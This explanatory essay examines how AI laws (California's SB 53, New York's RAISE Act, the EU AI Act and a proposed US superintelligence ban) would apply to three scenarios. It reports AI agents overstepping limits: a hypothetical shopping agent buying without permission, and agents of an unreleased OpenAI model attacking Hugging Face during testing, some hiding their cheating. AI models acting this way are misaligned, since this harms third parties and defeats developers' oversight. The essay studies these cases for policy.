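Slowdowns that outsiders could verify, like those Adler called for, would probably require a law. Every law needs a trigger, the fact that makes its duties apply. For AI, the trigger might be a system's abilities, the amount of computing used to build a model, or the harm a product did to a customer. The choice of trigger determines whether a law covers superintelligence, agents, both or neither, so it shows lawmakers' priorities better than a count of their bills.

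### From superintelligence to shopping

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets the threshold furthest from current AI systems. It calls for a ban only on systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which no agent on sale in 2026 can do. The statement is a petition and has no legal force.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would reach much further. The bill counts two kinds of AI as superintelligence: AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would ban both permanently. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single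 calculations by a computer) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover models of a size that was new in 2023.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. American states have already passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

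New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". According to Nemko Digital, providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act has no separate category for agents, but an agent can fall under these rules because of the model it runs on, or under the Act's rules for high-risk uses if someone uses it for a listed purpose such as screening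 job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027.

Most measures written specifically for agents are voluntary. Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to make particular people accountable for it, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. In February the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started work on standards for agents, including standards for security and for how agents identify themselves to other software. Companies can't be fined for ignoring such standards, but a court could consult them when deciding whether a company had been careless.

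Consumer-protection and computer-misuse laws are much older than agents and apply whatever technology someone used.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence or a "precursor" trait; for the pause, 10^25 operations | Do not build or deploy; after the pause, get federal approval | Introduced September 2026; not law | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
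| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; for some duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Being a large frontier developer | Publish frameworks and report incidents; in Illinois, yearly audits from 2028 | From January 2027 | In New York, $1 million for a first violation |
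| AI Act, models with systemic risk (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Framework for agentic AI (Singapore) | Deploying an agent | Limit its access; name accountable people | Voluntary, January 2026 | None |
| Consumer-protection law | A misleading claim, faulty product or unauthorised payment | Honest selling; refunds in some cases | In force | Varies by country |
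| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Intentional access without permission | Stay out of other people's computers | In force since 1986 | Prison; damages |

### A shopping agent that buys without permission

Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare running shoes, and it orders a pair for $180. Laws on frontier models are almost useless here, even if the agent runs on one of the largest models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the same fault caused five million such orders, they would total $900 million, still below the threshold. The company would also argue that the orders were not a single incident.

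Consumer law is more useful, but how well it protects a customer depends on what counts as permission. Under a US federal law of 2000, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the customer. Congress was thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed rules. An agent that buys something when asked only to compare products raises a harder question, because the customer did give it a task and a credit card. US law generally limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a bank could argue that customers who store a card in a shopping agent have authorised its purchases.

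Shoppers in the EU can avoid much of this argument because they may return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. That right would cover the shoes, but not a concert ticket for a particular evening.

The company that sold the agent may also be liable. If it advertised that the agent would always ask before paying, a regulator could treat the claim as deceptive. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices such claims, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. In January 2026, California stopped companies from defending themselves in civil cases by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, although the customer must still prove the rest of the case.

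A shop may object to an AI agent even when the customer using it does not. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so courts may end up using an anti-hacking law to decide which shops an agent can enter.

Existing law therefore covers the shopping agent reasonably well on paper, but few people will go to court over $180. A clear standard for when an agent must ask for consent would probably help shoppers more than another law on catastrophic risk, particularly if banks used it to settle disputed payments.

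### An unreleased model that breaks into another company

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the attack on Hugging Face badly, even though the attack looks like plain hacking. The Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A model is not a person in law, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff intended the attack. Victims of hacking can also sue under the Act, but it excludes claims about negligent software design. A victim would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim, arguing that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care with its tests. The warning that one of its teams saw in late May would be useful evidence.

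SB 53 was in force in July, but it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. There is a decent argument that this category applies, because some agents tried to hide their cheating and OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, not deception. But OpenAI disclosed the attack that month, within 15 days of working out that its agents were responsible, so the law's 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference.

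The European Commission is testing how far the AI Act reaches. Its AI Office, which gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The questions cover model security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. They include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

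According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. The answer may not be simple, because Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, but it has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal dispute, which is whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies were running tests. OpenAI also never meant to release the main model in its attack.

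The Commission can reasonably answer that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption covered everything a company did before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. Stanciuc's account includes the related theory that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

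The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. Although the agents attacked real computers, an accident fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's case looks stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Versions of some of Anthropic's models reached customers, so it is harder to call the tests pre-market work. OpenAI can argue that it never put its main model on the market. A ruling on that basis would oddly let a company keep its most capable model outside the Act by never selling it, even while thousands of copies worked inside the company.

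A ruling for the Commission would also have drawbacks. Companies find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and the Act requires tests of models with systemic risk. A company that feared a large fine for every accident might test less or keep quiet about what it found. The Commission could reduce that danger by penalising companies that seal test environments badly or ignore warnings, and by being more lenient with those that disclose promptly.

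The dispute matters because the possible fines are large. Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have $100 billion in combined annualized revenue. If that rate lasted a year, fines of 3% of revenue would total about $3 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission can also order corrective measures, which might affect a laboratory's work more than a fine.

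### A system that does not exist yet

The Sanders and Casar bill applies most clearly to a hypothetical superintelligence, but that is also where it would be hardest to enforce. It would be unsafe to test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, and if the system succeeded, no court would remain to impose a prison sentence. A ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might therefore come too late.

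State frontier laws would not forbid such a system. Its developer would have to publish a framework, report certain incidents and, in Illinois, submit to audits. These requirements could reveal danger early, but a company that met them could keep building the system. The EU can order changes to a model and restrict its sale, although the research exemption might again cover a system that stayed inside the laboratory.

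The bill deals with the timing problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives examples, including the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This list has attracted the most serious criticism of the bill.

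*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six traits, even for internal use. These traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to do both, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already have. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly, without intending to.

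The criticism is largely right about the wording, which, taken literally, would cover ordinary office products that have no plausible connection to human extinction. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to bluff in a game, and a coding agent can edit the files that contain its own instructions.

Casar replied at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build something more advanced is irresponsible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that his first announcement of the bill cited the Hugging Face attack. So the sponsors presumably included today's frontier models on purpose, because they consider some existing systems early evidence of the danger. That reason does not justify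 a text that might also cover an office assistant.

The strongest defence the sponsors could offer for having a list is that any enforceable ban has to begin before superintelligence exists, and therefore with traits that weaker systems share. But the list could still set limits, for instance by applying only to models above a computing threshold, or only to deception that a model carries out against its own developer, as SB 53 does. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar propose that the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that they expect companies to repair some models instead of destroying them. A ban on possessing such a model would then need an exception for whoever repairs it.

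That summary also defined superintelligence more broadly than Stan does. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say the best models in 2026 already do. Early critics were responding to this version. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argued that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical progress, productivity and lower costs for families. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wanted an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. The narrower definition addresses ITIF's objection more than Marcus's, since the ban is still permanent. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, and Pinsent Masons reports that supporters of a similar ban in Britain are working with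 legislators in other countries.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. It would not affect most office agents and would target the mechanism that people who expect an intelligence explosion fear most. But recursive self-improvement would be hard to measure. Reason observes that the larger bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A law might copy the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but METR's estimates of the pace varied widely with its assumptions, and much of its evidence is secret, so a prosecutor could hardly prove a crime on that basis. Requiring companies to give a regulator the data that METR saw would be a more practical first step.

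### Where rules for catastrophic risk leave gaps

Rules made for catastrophic risk cover some agents, because the most capable agents run on the models those rules were written for. They are also the main rules that apply to models no customer has used. But whether they apply usually depends on the amount of computation used to train a model, which doesn't measure what an agent can access. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations falls below every threshold in the table even if its owner gives it a company's bank password, while a chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds them all even if it has no tools. The thresholds also don't take into account how many copies of a model are running.

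Many companies that sell AI agents do not train the underlying models. A small company can build a shopping agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the legal duties for frontier models then stay with the model's developer. This makes sense for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, since only the developer can retrain the model. It works badly for unauthorised purchases, because the seller chose the agent's permissions and the developer may never hear about the complaint.

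A law aimed at this gap could regulate agents based on what they can access. It might apply to any agent that can spend a customer's money or run commands on a computer the agent's owner does not control, and require a spending limit, a record of the agent's actions and a way to stop it. Such a law would cover small models with dangerous permissions but not powerful chatbots, so it could add to the frontier laws but not replace them. Singapore's framework already recommends much of this, and lawmakers would have to decide which parts to make compulsory.

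Some American proposals already address present and future harms together. In March 2026 Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation. The moratorium would apply whether the computing was for office agents or for superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying it without complying. A proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn combines a similar programme, which would collect data on loss of control, with protections for children who use chatbots.

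Bills that combine both subjects show that lawmakers can draft rules for superintelligence without displacing work on current products. The two subjects may still get unequal attention, since legislators can bargain away one part of a bill to save another. These proposals come from both parties, which makes them a possible basis for compromise.

The easiest gap to close may be the lack of near-miss reporting. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, but the frontier laws mostly require reports only after serious harm or clear deception. What OpenAI's team saw in late May probably met none of these laws' definitions. A duty to report it would have given OpenAI and a regulator about six weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face.
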